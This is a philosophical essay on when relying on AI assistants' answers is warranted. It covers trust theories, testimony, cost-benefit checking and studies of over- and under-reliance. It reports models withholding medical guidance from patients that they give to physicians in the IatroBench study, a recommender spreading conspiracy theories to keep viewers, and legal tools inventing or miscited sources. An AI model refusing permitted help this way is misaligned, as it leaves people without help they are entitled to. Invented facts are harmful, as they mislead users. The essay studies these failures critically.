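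Simion and Kelp distinguish two sources of functions. A design function comes from the designer's intentions, and an etiological function comes from a history of success. Knives, for example, still exist partly because they have cut things in the past and people benefited. The two functions can conflict, as in Simion and Kelp's imagined cancer-detecting AI, whose design leaves it unable to recognize the simplest tumours. It works exactly as designed, but such systems exist because they find tumours. Simion and Kelp let this etiological function override the design function, so the system is less trustworthy than a rival that recognizes simple tumours.

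Their account has a plausible implication for the deadline case. Practices buy tax assistants for correct tax information. If that is why such products survive, an assistant that invents dates fails to fulfil its function, even if it runs exactly as its engineers designed it to.

It is hard to say what a product's function is. The philosopher J. Adam Carter raised the example of YouTube's recommender system, which exists to keep people watching. It could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and it would then be odd to call it trustworthy. Kelp and Simion (2024) reply in *Trustworthy AI* that the system is trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories, just as someone can be a trustworthy gang member. That answer is consistent, but it makes the word "trustworthy" less useful to a buyer. General chatbots may remain in use partly because people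 enjoy fluent, agreeable answers. If so, a chatbot could be trustworthy at pleasing its users and still be unreliable about dates.

Another objection is that a machine can't betray anyone. Kelp and Simion answer with an example from Katherine Hawley. If your colleague John brings extra sandwiches to work every day, you may predict that he will do so tomorrow, but he doesn't owe you any. Trust involves the expectation that someone ought to do something, and on their account we can have that expectation of a machine because its function sets norms for it. This kind of expectation seems too weak to explain betrayal. A broken kettle fails to boil water as it ought to, but it would be strange for its owner to resent it.

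Kelp and Simion also argue that patients will refuse to use excellent diagnostic systems unless they trust them, so a good theory should allow such trust to be rational. Under either theory, evidence that a system finds tumours reliably would give those patients a reason to use it. Both sides also recommend that the accountant find out beforehand how well the assistant does this particular job, but they differ on what kind of complaint is fitting afterwards.

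### Does a model's word count for anything by default?

Philosophers of testimony ask when a hearer is justified in believing something because somebody said it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main answers. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, say the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, say the hearer may believe what the speaker says unless there is reason to doubt it.

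Each view has trouble with ordinary cases. A three-year-old has no independent evidence that parents usually tell the truth, yet surely learns from them. A visitor who asks a stranger for directions knows almost nothing about them, but seems justified in believing the answer. These cases support Reid's view. But if no positive reasons are necessary, a reader would be justified in believing any anonymous blogger, and critics of non-reductionism find this gullible. Hybrid views are meant to keep the strengths of both. One hybrid view requires the hearer to have only enough reason to make belief not irrational, but requires the speaker to be reliable in fact.

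A chatbot's answer is as friendly and direct as the stranger's directions, but the accountant knows as little about where it came from as the reader knows about the blogger. Reid defends believing by default on the grounds that people are disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Chatbot users still have the last two traits, but a chatbot is not automatically disposed to tell the truth. Training can make a model more truthful, but a person who knows that a particular product is truthful already has the kind of positive reason for belief that Hume's followers require.

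A non-reductionist could reply that hearers don't need to know why a source deserves belief, just as they don't need a theory of eyesight to believe what they see. This may be true of a child who asks a very reliable model about dinosaurs. It isn't true of the accountant, because even on Reid's view hearers aren't entitled to believe a source while they have an unanswered reason for doubt. Anyone who knows that assistants sometimes invent facts has such a reason, and must answer it with evidence about this assistant or this kind of question. The two theories therefore require nearly the same thing of informed adults.

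The evidence also has to be specific enough to the kind of claim being made. Global reductionism holds that it is enough to know that testimony in general is reliable. One objection is that reliability varies by subject. Your friends are probably very good at reporting their own taste in music and less good on politics. An assistant's average accuracy is too general for the same reason. Local reductionism instead requires evidence that the speaker is reliable about this sort of thing on this occasion, which is what the accountant needs for an unusual filing date. Asking the assistant whether it is sure doesn't help much, since its reply is one more output from the same source.

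Sparrow and Flenady would object to treating the answer as testimony. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom to argue that asserting a claim is an action, so only moral agents can give and evaluate reasons in conversation. But a thermometer, for example, can justify a belief without being an agent.

### Reading a model like an instrument

A nurse who reads 38.5 °C on a thermometer is justified in believing it because the reading depends on the patient's temperature and somebody has tested how closely. The manufacturer states a margin of error and the temperature range over which it holds. Using the thermometer in an oven would be a mistake even if it kept showing plausible numbers.

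Tests of how often a language model's answers are right can similarly justify relying on it, and they make questions about its feelings and intentions irrelevant. But the accountant with a deadline has much less evidence than the nurse. A thermometer measures one quantity, so a test on fifty patients is good evidence of how accurate it will be on the next. An assistant answers questions about company tax, inheritance and payroll, worded however the accountant likes, and success on one question may be little evidence of success on another. The answer also comes without a margin of error or a warning that the question lies outside the tested range. It is a finished sentence that the accountant can paste into an email, whereas the nurse has to interpret the thermometer's number.

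The nurse's warrant also depends on other people. Most nurses don't test their thermometers, so they believe the manufacturer's statement about accuracy or trust the hospital to have checked. An accountant who treats the assistant as an instrument likewise has to rely on someone's testimony about its range. The software firm could provide this by testing the assistant on particular kinds of filing question and publishing the results.

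### When a check pays for itself

Even with good test results, some errors remain, and the accountant has to decide which answers to check. A simple rule is that a check pays when

(chance of error) × (loss if wrong) > cost of checking

Looking up a published deadline may take only a minute, but many tax questions take longer. Suppose a check costs $20 of an accountant's time and always finds the right answer, while acting on a false answer costs $200. The check is then worth its cost whenever the chance that the answer is false is above 10% ($20/$200).

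Suppose further that 90% of the accountant's questions are common ones, which the assistant answers with 99% accuracy, and 10% are rare ones, which it answers with only 60% accuracy. The figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Strasser, in *Why a careless use of AI tools*, cites research by McCoy and colleagues which found that language models do worse on rare tasks than on common ones. The average error rate is

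0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%

Paying $20 for a check is worthwhile on a rare question, where the expected loss from an unchecked answer is $80, four times the cost of the check. It is wasteful on a common question, where the expected loss is only $2, a tenth of the cost. Someone who used the average error rate for every question would never pay for a check, because the expected loss at that rate is 4.9% of $200, or $9.80.

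The rule would be easy to apply if the accountant could tell the two kinds of question apart, but the wording of the answers doesn't help. Over a hundred questions, an accountant who never checks can expect to lose $980, while one who always checks spends $2,000. Never checking is the better of these two policies. An accountant who follows it is reasoning correctly from the available information, but will still pass on about four false answers to rare questions per hundred questions.

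If a warning appeared on every rare question and no others, the accountant could check those ten answers for $200 and leave the rest unchecked, at an expected loss of $180. The total of $380 is $600 less than the cost of never checking, so the warning is worth an average of $6 for each of the hundred questions. Real warnings make mistakes, but one that marks 80% of the rare questions and 10% of the common ones would still save $318 per hundred questions. The last row of the table is for an assistant that links each answer to the exact passage that settles it, which reduces the cost of a check to $1.

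| What the accountant does with 100 answers | Checks | Cost of checking | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 0 | $0 | $980 | $980 |
| Checks everything | 100 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Checks the rare questions, using a perfect warning | 10 | $200 | $180 | $380 |
| Checks what an imperfect warning marks | 17 | $340 | $322 | $662 |
| Checks everything, using a good link | 100 | $100 | $0 | $100 |

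With these numbers, a warning is worth following only if it is at least 2.7 times as likely to appear on a rare question as on a common one. A line below every answer saying that AI can make mistakes is true, but it is equally likely to appear on both, so it doesn't help the accountant choose what to check. Someone who checked every answer because of it would spend $1,020 more than someone who ignored it.

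The assistant could also do the sorting by abstaining. An accountant who gets no answer looks the matter up for $20, so the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%. This works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, and calibration averaged over all questions isn't enough. A model that reported 95% confidence on every question would be almost perfectly calibrated here, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which questions to leave unanswered.

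In the example, the accountant spends $20 worth of time on a check, while the client bears the $200 penalty for an error. If the accountant expects to bear only $40 of that loss, through an awkward conversation or a reduced fee, checking a rare question saves the accountant $16 on average and no longer seems worth $20. The rule gives the right answer only if the accountant counts the client's full loss, which is one reason to have professional duties to check.

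The cost of checking also depends on who does it. An experienced accountant may notice that a short first accounting year is unusual even if the answer doesn't flag it. Strasser points out that checking takes expertise that beginners lack. If a check would take $100 of a beginner's time, it wouldn't be worth doing even at a 40% chance of error, where the expected loss is $80. The people least able to spot a doubtful answer may therefore also have the least reason to check it, and might do better to ask a professional first.

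### Three conditions for warranted reliance

The accountant's grounds for relying on an answer depend partly on what the assistant provides along with it. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) try to say what a system must provide. They ask whether a particular user, in a particular situation, has adequate grounds to rely on an output, verify it, contest it or leave it alone. They treat accuracy as a precondition and add three requirements.

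Epistemic humility means that the system shows the limits of its competence when the user is deciding whether to rely on its answer. A good warning includes what the user can do about the limit, such as looking up the rule for short accounting years on the tax authority's website. The warning must also persist through the conversation. If the accountant asks "Are you sure?", the system shouldn't drop it unless it has found new evidence.

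Epistemic access means that the user can, in practice, inspect the evidence for a claim, see why the system selected it, and challenge the result. A citation alone is not enough. Karnatak and colleagues discuss a study by Magesh and colleagues of three commercial legal research tools, which gave hallucinated responses to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these responses cited a real source that did not support the claim. A lawyer can discover an invented case with one search, but may have to read and analyse a real one to see that it doesn't support the claim. In the table's terms, checking such a citation appears to cost $1 but actually costs far more.

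The remaining requirement is resistance to epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs done to people as knowers. One kind is testimonial injustice, in which prejudice makes others less likely to believe a speaker. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials repeatedly dismissed residents' reports of discoloured, foul-smelling tap water before academic researchers found alarming levels of lead. Another kind, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of some people's experience. For Karnatak and colleagues, a system resists such injustice if it gives the same evidence the same weight whatever a person's apparent identity, and takes seriously the needs of people without professional status.

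The framework's requirements come from philosophical work on human testimony, in which a trustworthy source must be competent and responsive to the audience. The humility requirement comes from competence, which includes knowing where one's competence ends. The access and recognition requirements come from responsiveness. Access draws on Edward Craig's idea that a good informant must show some sign the inquirer can use to judge whether to rely on them. The calculation above supports Craig, since a sign that separates common from rare questions was worth $6 a question. It also suggests that humility and access overlap more than the framework allows, because a well-placed warning is such a sign.

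Karnatak and colleagues advise against judging an answer's reliability by the model's own statements of confidence, which tend to cluster near certainty however accurate the answers are. A careful user who attends to these statements would therefore be misled. Karnatak and colleagues prefer signals such as the quality of the documents a search has found, or whether the sources agree. They also propose "calibrated friction", meaning that the interface should slow the user down in proportion to the risk of relying on the output. For example, a tax assistant might prompt the accountant to open the source before copying a rare date, but not a common one.

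### Advice for a psychiatrist and for a patient

The IatroBench benchmark (Gringras, 2026) tests whether models cause harm by withholding medical help. In each of its 60 clinical scenarios, the usual routes to help are unavailable or have already failed. Six leading models answered every scenario ten times each, for a total of 3,600 responses.

For 22 of the scenarios, Gringras compared patient and physician versions of the same request, with identical clinical facts. Across the five models in this comparison, the physician received more complete guidance. In the motivating example, a psychiatrist got detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose of medication, while a patient with the same problem got a general suggestion to see a professional. A language model used as a grader found no harm from withholding help in 73% of the responses that a physician had judged harmful for that reason.

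Karnatak and colleagues see failures of all three conditions here, though they regard only the first as directly documented. The models give less help to people without professional status, which is a failure of recognition. The patient can't find out what the model has withheld or how to challenge the decision, so access may be lacking. The patient also can't tell whether the model lacks the information or is withholding it, which would be a failure of humility. Karnatak and colleagues conclude that a refusal's cautious tone isn't enough reason to rely on it.

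That conclusion seems right, and accuracy scores alone would not have led to it. A patient who reads "please see a professional" may reasonably infer that no safe general advice exists, but the guidance given to the psychiatrist shows that it does.

### Are all three conditions necessary?

Karnatak and colleagues make the stronger claim that each condition is necessary, so doing well on one can't make up for failing another. They argue that removing any one condition leaves a distinct defect. A system with access and recognition but no humility could still express more confidence than its evidence supports. One without access could be modest and respectful yet leave users unable to inspect anything. One without resistance to injustice could be modest and open but rely on sources that marginalize some communities.

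This shows that the conditions are distinct, but it doesn't yet show that a user of the defective system lacks adequate grounds. In the last row of the table, the user has adequate grounds even though the system lacks humility. If a link lets the accountant confirm any date for $1, even the common answers are worth checking, because each carries an expected loss of $2. A perfect warning would therefore add nothing, however overconfident the assistant is. Karnatak and colleagues count adequate grounds to verify as part of what a trustworthy system provides, and this accountant has them.

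Access faces a counterexample from medicine. Simion and Kelp argue that a diagnostic system can be trustworthy without being particularly explainable to patients, because no amount of explanation would give most laypeople much understanding of a complicated diagnosis. They contrast this with a credit-scoring system, where a rejected applicant needs the reasons in order to improve the score. Somebody must be able to inspect the diagnostic system, but it needn't be the patient, who can have good grounds for relying on a diagnosis if independent researchers have tested the system thoroughly on similar patients, much as the nurse has good grounds for believing the thermometer.

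If the threshold for one condition can fall to zero when another safeguard is good enough, then one condition can make up for another. This would undercut Karnatak and colleagues' claim even though they could reply that thresholds depend on context, so that little humility is needed where answers are easy to check, and little access where outside testing is strong. Their claim is more convincing as design advice, because checks in law and medicine are rarely easy, nobody knows the error rate for the question at hand, and a user who sees no warning has little reason to open the link.

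Resistance to injustice is the hardest to fit into an account of warranted reliance. The psychiatrist in the IatroBench example may have excellent grounds for following the model's guidance, even though the model treats patients unfairly. That unfairness is a serious fault, but it doesn't make the psychiatrist's belief less justified. The patient's complaint is mainly about not getting help.

In other cases, injustice does weaken the grounds for relying on an output. Karnatak and colleagues also discuss Wilson and Caliskan's audit of résumé-screening models, which put different names on otherwise identical résumés. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the racial comparisons. A recruiter who takes such a ranking as evidence of qualifications is relying on a ranking that partly reflects the candidates' names. Here the injustice undermines warrant by making the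 output less accurate, and accuracy was already a precondition for warrant.

Kay and colleagues note that generative models tend to reproduce the voices that dominate online and leave out marginalized ones. People whose circumstances the training data seldom cover will ask more of the rare questions that a model answers badly. Suppose half of a client's questions are rare, instead of a tenth. The error rate for that client is then 20.5%, and an unchecked answer carries an expected loss of $41, twice the cost of a check. The published average error rate of 4.9%, though accurate, would lead this client to check nothing, when checking everything is the better policy.

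## Does people's trust follow how reliable the answers are?

Knowing that some answers need more checking than others only helps if people can tell which ones they are. People can over-rely on an assistant by accepting wrong answers, or under-rely on it by rejecting right ones. Someone can do both and still seem to trust the assistant about the right amount. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and an accountant accepts 90% of its answers at random. Out of a hundred answers, the accountant will on average accept nine wrong ones and reject nine right ones. The most useful experiments therefore record separately what people do with right answers and with wrong ones.

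### What readers can tell from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. The study showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer to each question, usually followed by an explanation. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Participants never saw these probabilities.

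For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the model's ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations gave readers very little of the useful information in the models' probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

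Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so people used to easier questions could reasonably have expected better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

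In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants had less confidence in explanations that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure", as they should. But they also had more confidence in longer explanations (for GPT-3.5, typically 115 words rather than 34), even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A paragraph of tax background would probably have made the accountant more confident in the October date without making the date more likely to be right.

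In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. People who know little about a subject and can't look anything up may still do best to accept a mediocre model's answer.

### Accepting wrong answers

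In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied questions that participants could solve themselves with a little thought. They used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

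In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with the assistant answered 71.0% correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

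Participants consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so their trust depended only a little on how reliable the answers were. They were also more confident in their answers than the people working alone (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers.

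Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. The 79.8% figure probably overstates it, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, but it includes questions on which people never opened the assistant. If the wrong answers did no harm on those questions, accuracy dropped by about 27 percentage points on the questions where people did consult it.

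Participants had little reason to expect deliberately wrong answers from a popular chatbot, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better source can be sensible. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the assistant's wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them, but a second experiment with 485 people found no link between intelligence and following the assistant's advice.

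*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether errors in ChatGPT-4o's recommendations mislead doctors. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations and conventional resources. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

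The doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores are averages over six cases, and the flawed set had errors in only three of them. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about twice as large. Every doctor in the trial had access to a model's recommendations, so the trial can't show whether doctors did worse with the flawed set than they would have with no model.

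Experience seems to give some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and involved no generative model, but an experienced accountant might likewise reject a wrong date from a generative model more often than a trainee would, though not reliably.

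Evidence from real clinics looks more reassuring, but it is not conclusive. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. When the researchers tried to tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, they did little better than chance. They take this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the assessments. But the notes would also be hard to tell apart if doctors copied a chatbot that mostly agreed with what they would have written anyway.

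### Rejecting right answers

People can also do much worse by ignoring good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases either with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Yet the model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors with access to the model got almost none of this benefit, perhaps because they rejected good suggestions or did not ask questions that produced them.

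Later results are better. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with AI outperformed doctors using conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. But the doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in the same people. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the doctor saw the response of an assistant built on the open model Llama 4 Scout and could then keep or change the original answer. The assistant had searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and it cited what it found.

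With the assistant, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was wrong and the assistant was right, the doctor switched to the right answer 64% of the time. When the doctor was right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65% of the time. The two error rates were therefore about equal, but the first situation was more common, so doctors rejected advice that would have corrected them 61 times and gave up a right answer because of wrong advice only 17 times.

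The counts Chanda and colleagues report also make it possible to work out how other policies would have done on the same 736 decisions:

| Policy | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors with the assistant, as observed | 608 | 82.6% |
| Copying every answer the assistant gave | 644 | 87.5% |
| Switching only when the assistant was right | 692 | 94.0% |

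The doctors would have done better by copying every answer than by judging which ones to accept. The table shows that a user who is often wrong can do worse by distrusting a good assistant than by trusting it too much. This doesn't mean that doctors should copy answers in a clinic, where nobody supplies a list of options and some errors are much more harmful than others. The questions also came from public test sets, which the model may have seen in training.

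*Do I Trust the AI?*, a 2026 study, found that doctors' scepticism about language models' diagnoses often came from not being able to see how the model had gathered evidence for its conclusion. Citations and explanations could help, but they can also make wrong answers more convincing.

### Sources and explanations

Chanda and colleagues also asked the doctors to judge whether each cited source supported the assistant's answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer itself. Doctors who started with a wrong answer and received right advice switched 77% of the time if they found at least one source supportive, and 34% of the time if they found none. Doctors who started with a right answer and received wrong advice gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases if they found at least one source supportive, and in 2 of 25 if they found none.

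These comparisons don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, and a doctor who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Looking at the sources was still worthwhile, because the assistant was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors found a supportive source and on 66% of the others. The danger is the minority of wrong answers whose sources look right, such as one that cites last year's notice from the tax authority.

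*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on people who mostly couldn't check the answers. The participants were high-school graduates, who saw hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

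| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support this only in part. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but much more for right ones. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%.

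No kind of explanation made participants good at spotting errors. Every group accepted about half of the wrong answers. The differences between groups are uncertain because each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to where the explanations came from. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, more than any other explanation, even though a different model had written those arguments after the answer was given. They rated the full reasoning, which DeepSeek R1 had produced before answering, helpful least often, at 56.5%. An accountant who asks an assistant to justify a date may likewise get a satisfying explanation that has little to do with where the date came from.

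### What people say about checking

In the winter of 2024–25, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT (*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 2025). Among those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% sometimes and 11% never. A quarter described checking more when an error would matter more, which is roughly what people would do if they weighed the effort of checking against the harm from an error.

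About half of respondents said that hallucinations had not changed their trust in the model, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Some of the last group apparently first learned about hallucinations from the example in the survey. One of them wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure", a reaction that could easily lead to under-reliance.

The 38% figure probably overstates how much checking people actually do. Ryser and colleagues noticed that some participants who said they always verified also admitted accepting the model's summaries uncritically. They recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, which may have attracted people interested in the subject. Two larger surveys they cite found less checking. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying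 it, and a survey by the consultancy EY found that fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content.

People's checking habits may be better where checking is easy and part of the job. Nizamani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields*, followed 211 students at an American university through seven assignments in the autumn of 2025. Checking was common in every subject, and most students reported using several methods. However, their course taught them to check and asked about it after each assignment, so they knew which answer their teachers hoped for. Programs are also unusually easy to test because students can run them, whereas a wrong date in an email can go unnoticed until it has consequences, such as a penalty notice.

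People in the experiments were less careful than the survey answers suggest. The doctors in Pakistan had just completed training in critical evaluation and could consult other resources, but the flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. Shaw and Nave's participants could have checked each answer with simple arithmetic, but accepted four out of five of the wrong ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since nobody in these experiments was treating a real patient or filing a real tax return, and people say they check more when the stakes are higher. Still, it suggests that developers and employers shouldn't count on users to catch errors just because users say they check.

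### What makes people rely on the right answers

Making people generally more suspicious is not enough, because they may then reject right answers too. Bo and colleagues, in a study cited by Palod and colleagues, examined several ways to influence how much people rely on language models' advice. The methods reduced over-reliance but did not make people better at relying on the advice when they should.

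Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback worked better in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people online. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group got neither. Among people who consulted the assistant, those given money and feedback rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% versus 88%), so the improvement didn't come from distrusting the assistant in general.

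People accepted 58% of the assistant's wrong answers even with money at stake and constant reminders that it made mistakes. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the feedback. Such feedback is rare outside a laboratory. The accountant learned of the error only when the client received a penalty, and may never find out about wrong answers that did no visible harm.

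Another approach is to match the wording to the model's own confidence, so that a doubtful answer begins with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by analysing only the answers in their experiments whose wording happened to match. For these answers, readers' confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the answers readers chose themselves were no more accurate, because those who doubted the model had no better answer of their own. An accountant who doubts a date can look it up, so well-matched wording should be more useful to them.

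Showing people arguments for and against an answer also seems promising. In the study by Palod and colleagues, these arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 7 percentage points compared with showing the answer alone, and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about 7 points. Both changes are in the right direction, but each amounts to only about seven judgments, and the researchers report no test of whether it could be due to chance. Sources may also help. Palod and colleagues describe experiments by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

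For doctors, the best evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Pakistan trial. The researchers gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, they saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average rating from three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

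The traffic light is a practical version of a warning that appears mainly on doubtful answers. Its usefulness depends on the three models not sharing the first model's mistakes, which is more likely when researchers inserted the errors than when the model made them itself. The overall score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether a red light sometimes made doctors reject correct advice.

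## If nobody knew the answer was false, can anyone be blamed?

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, even people paid for right answers accepted more than half of the wrong ones, so some false outputs will keep reaching people who act on them. Everyone involved can then often truthfully say they didn't know the output was false. Nobody at the developer or the software firm had seen the October date, and the accountant believed it.

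People are morally responsible for something when it is fitting to blame or credit them for it. Philosophers usually set two conditions for this. The control condition requires that people could choose what they did from a reasonable range of options, and the knowledge condition requires that they knew the relevant facts. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail lacks control, and a cook who serves peanuts from a packet labelled "almonds" lacks knowledge. We don't normally blame either of them for the resulting injury.

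An unverified output makes both conditions hard to meet. The developer chose the training documents and the tests, but no employee chose the October date or could have found it by reading the model's weights. The software firm decided to sell the assistant to accountants without knowing which dates it would give. The accountant had full control over the email to the client but believed it was correct. All three controlled something that led to the penalty, but none of them knew the date was wrong.

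But that fact was easy to find, because the tax authority had published it. In many of the accidents that philosophers discuss, nobody could have known beforehand what the machine would do.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The debate about such accidents goes back to 2004, when Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines cause harm for which we can't justly hold anyone responsible. With ordinary machines, responsibility depends on the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Operators who use the machine as described accept responsibility for the results. Someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

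The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. We can justly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and they can't control what they can't predict.
2. The programmer of a conventional program writes every instruction and can inspect and correct it, so its errors are the programmer's errors.
3. A neural network stores what it has learned in weights that nobody can read directly. Its makers have to infer what it knows by testing it.
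4. If the machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour also depends on surroundings that its makers don't control, and mistakes are part of how it learns.
5. Operators can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them.
6. For a growing class of machine behaviour, therefore, neither the makers nor the operators have enough control to be responsible.

Matthias adds that society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. One example is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer can say the elevator had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

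Only part of this applies to the deadline case. The assistant's model had stopped learning before the firm sold it, so the fourth step doesn't apply. The third mostly does, although researchers can now detect some signs of uncertainty inside a network. The fifth is the least convincing here. Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist, and points out that requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat its purpose. But the accountant is an expert and had access to a better source than the machine.

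### Doubts about the gap

Several philosophers deny that technology creates responsibility gaps. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard disagrees with both those who want to halt AI because of the gap and those who hope to bridge it. According to Löhr, who defends a separate gap for speech acts, Tigard and Köhler et al. have questioned whether the standard examples are more than accidents. If an elevator worked as advertised and someone still missed a meeting, perhaps nobody needs to answer for that. If a self-driving car hits someone, perhaps its maker should have tested it more, or the person behind the wheel should have paid attention.

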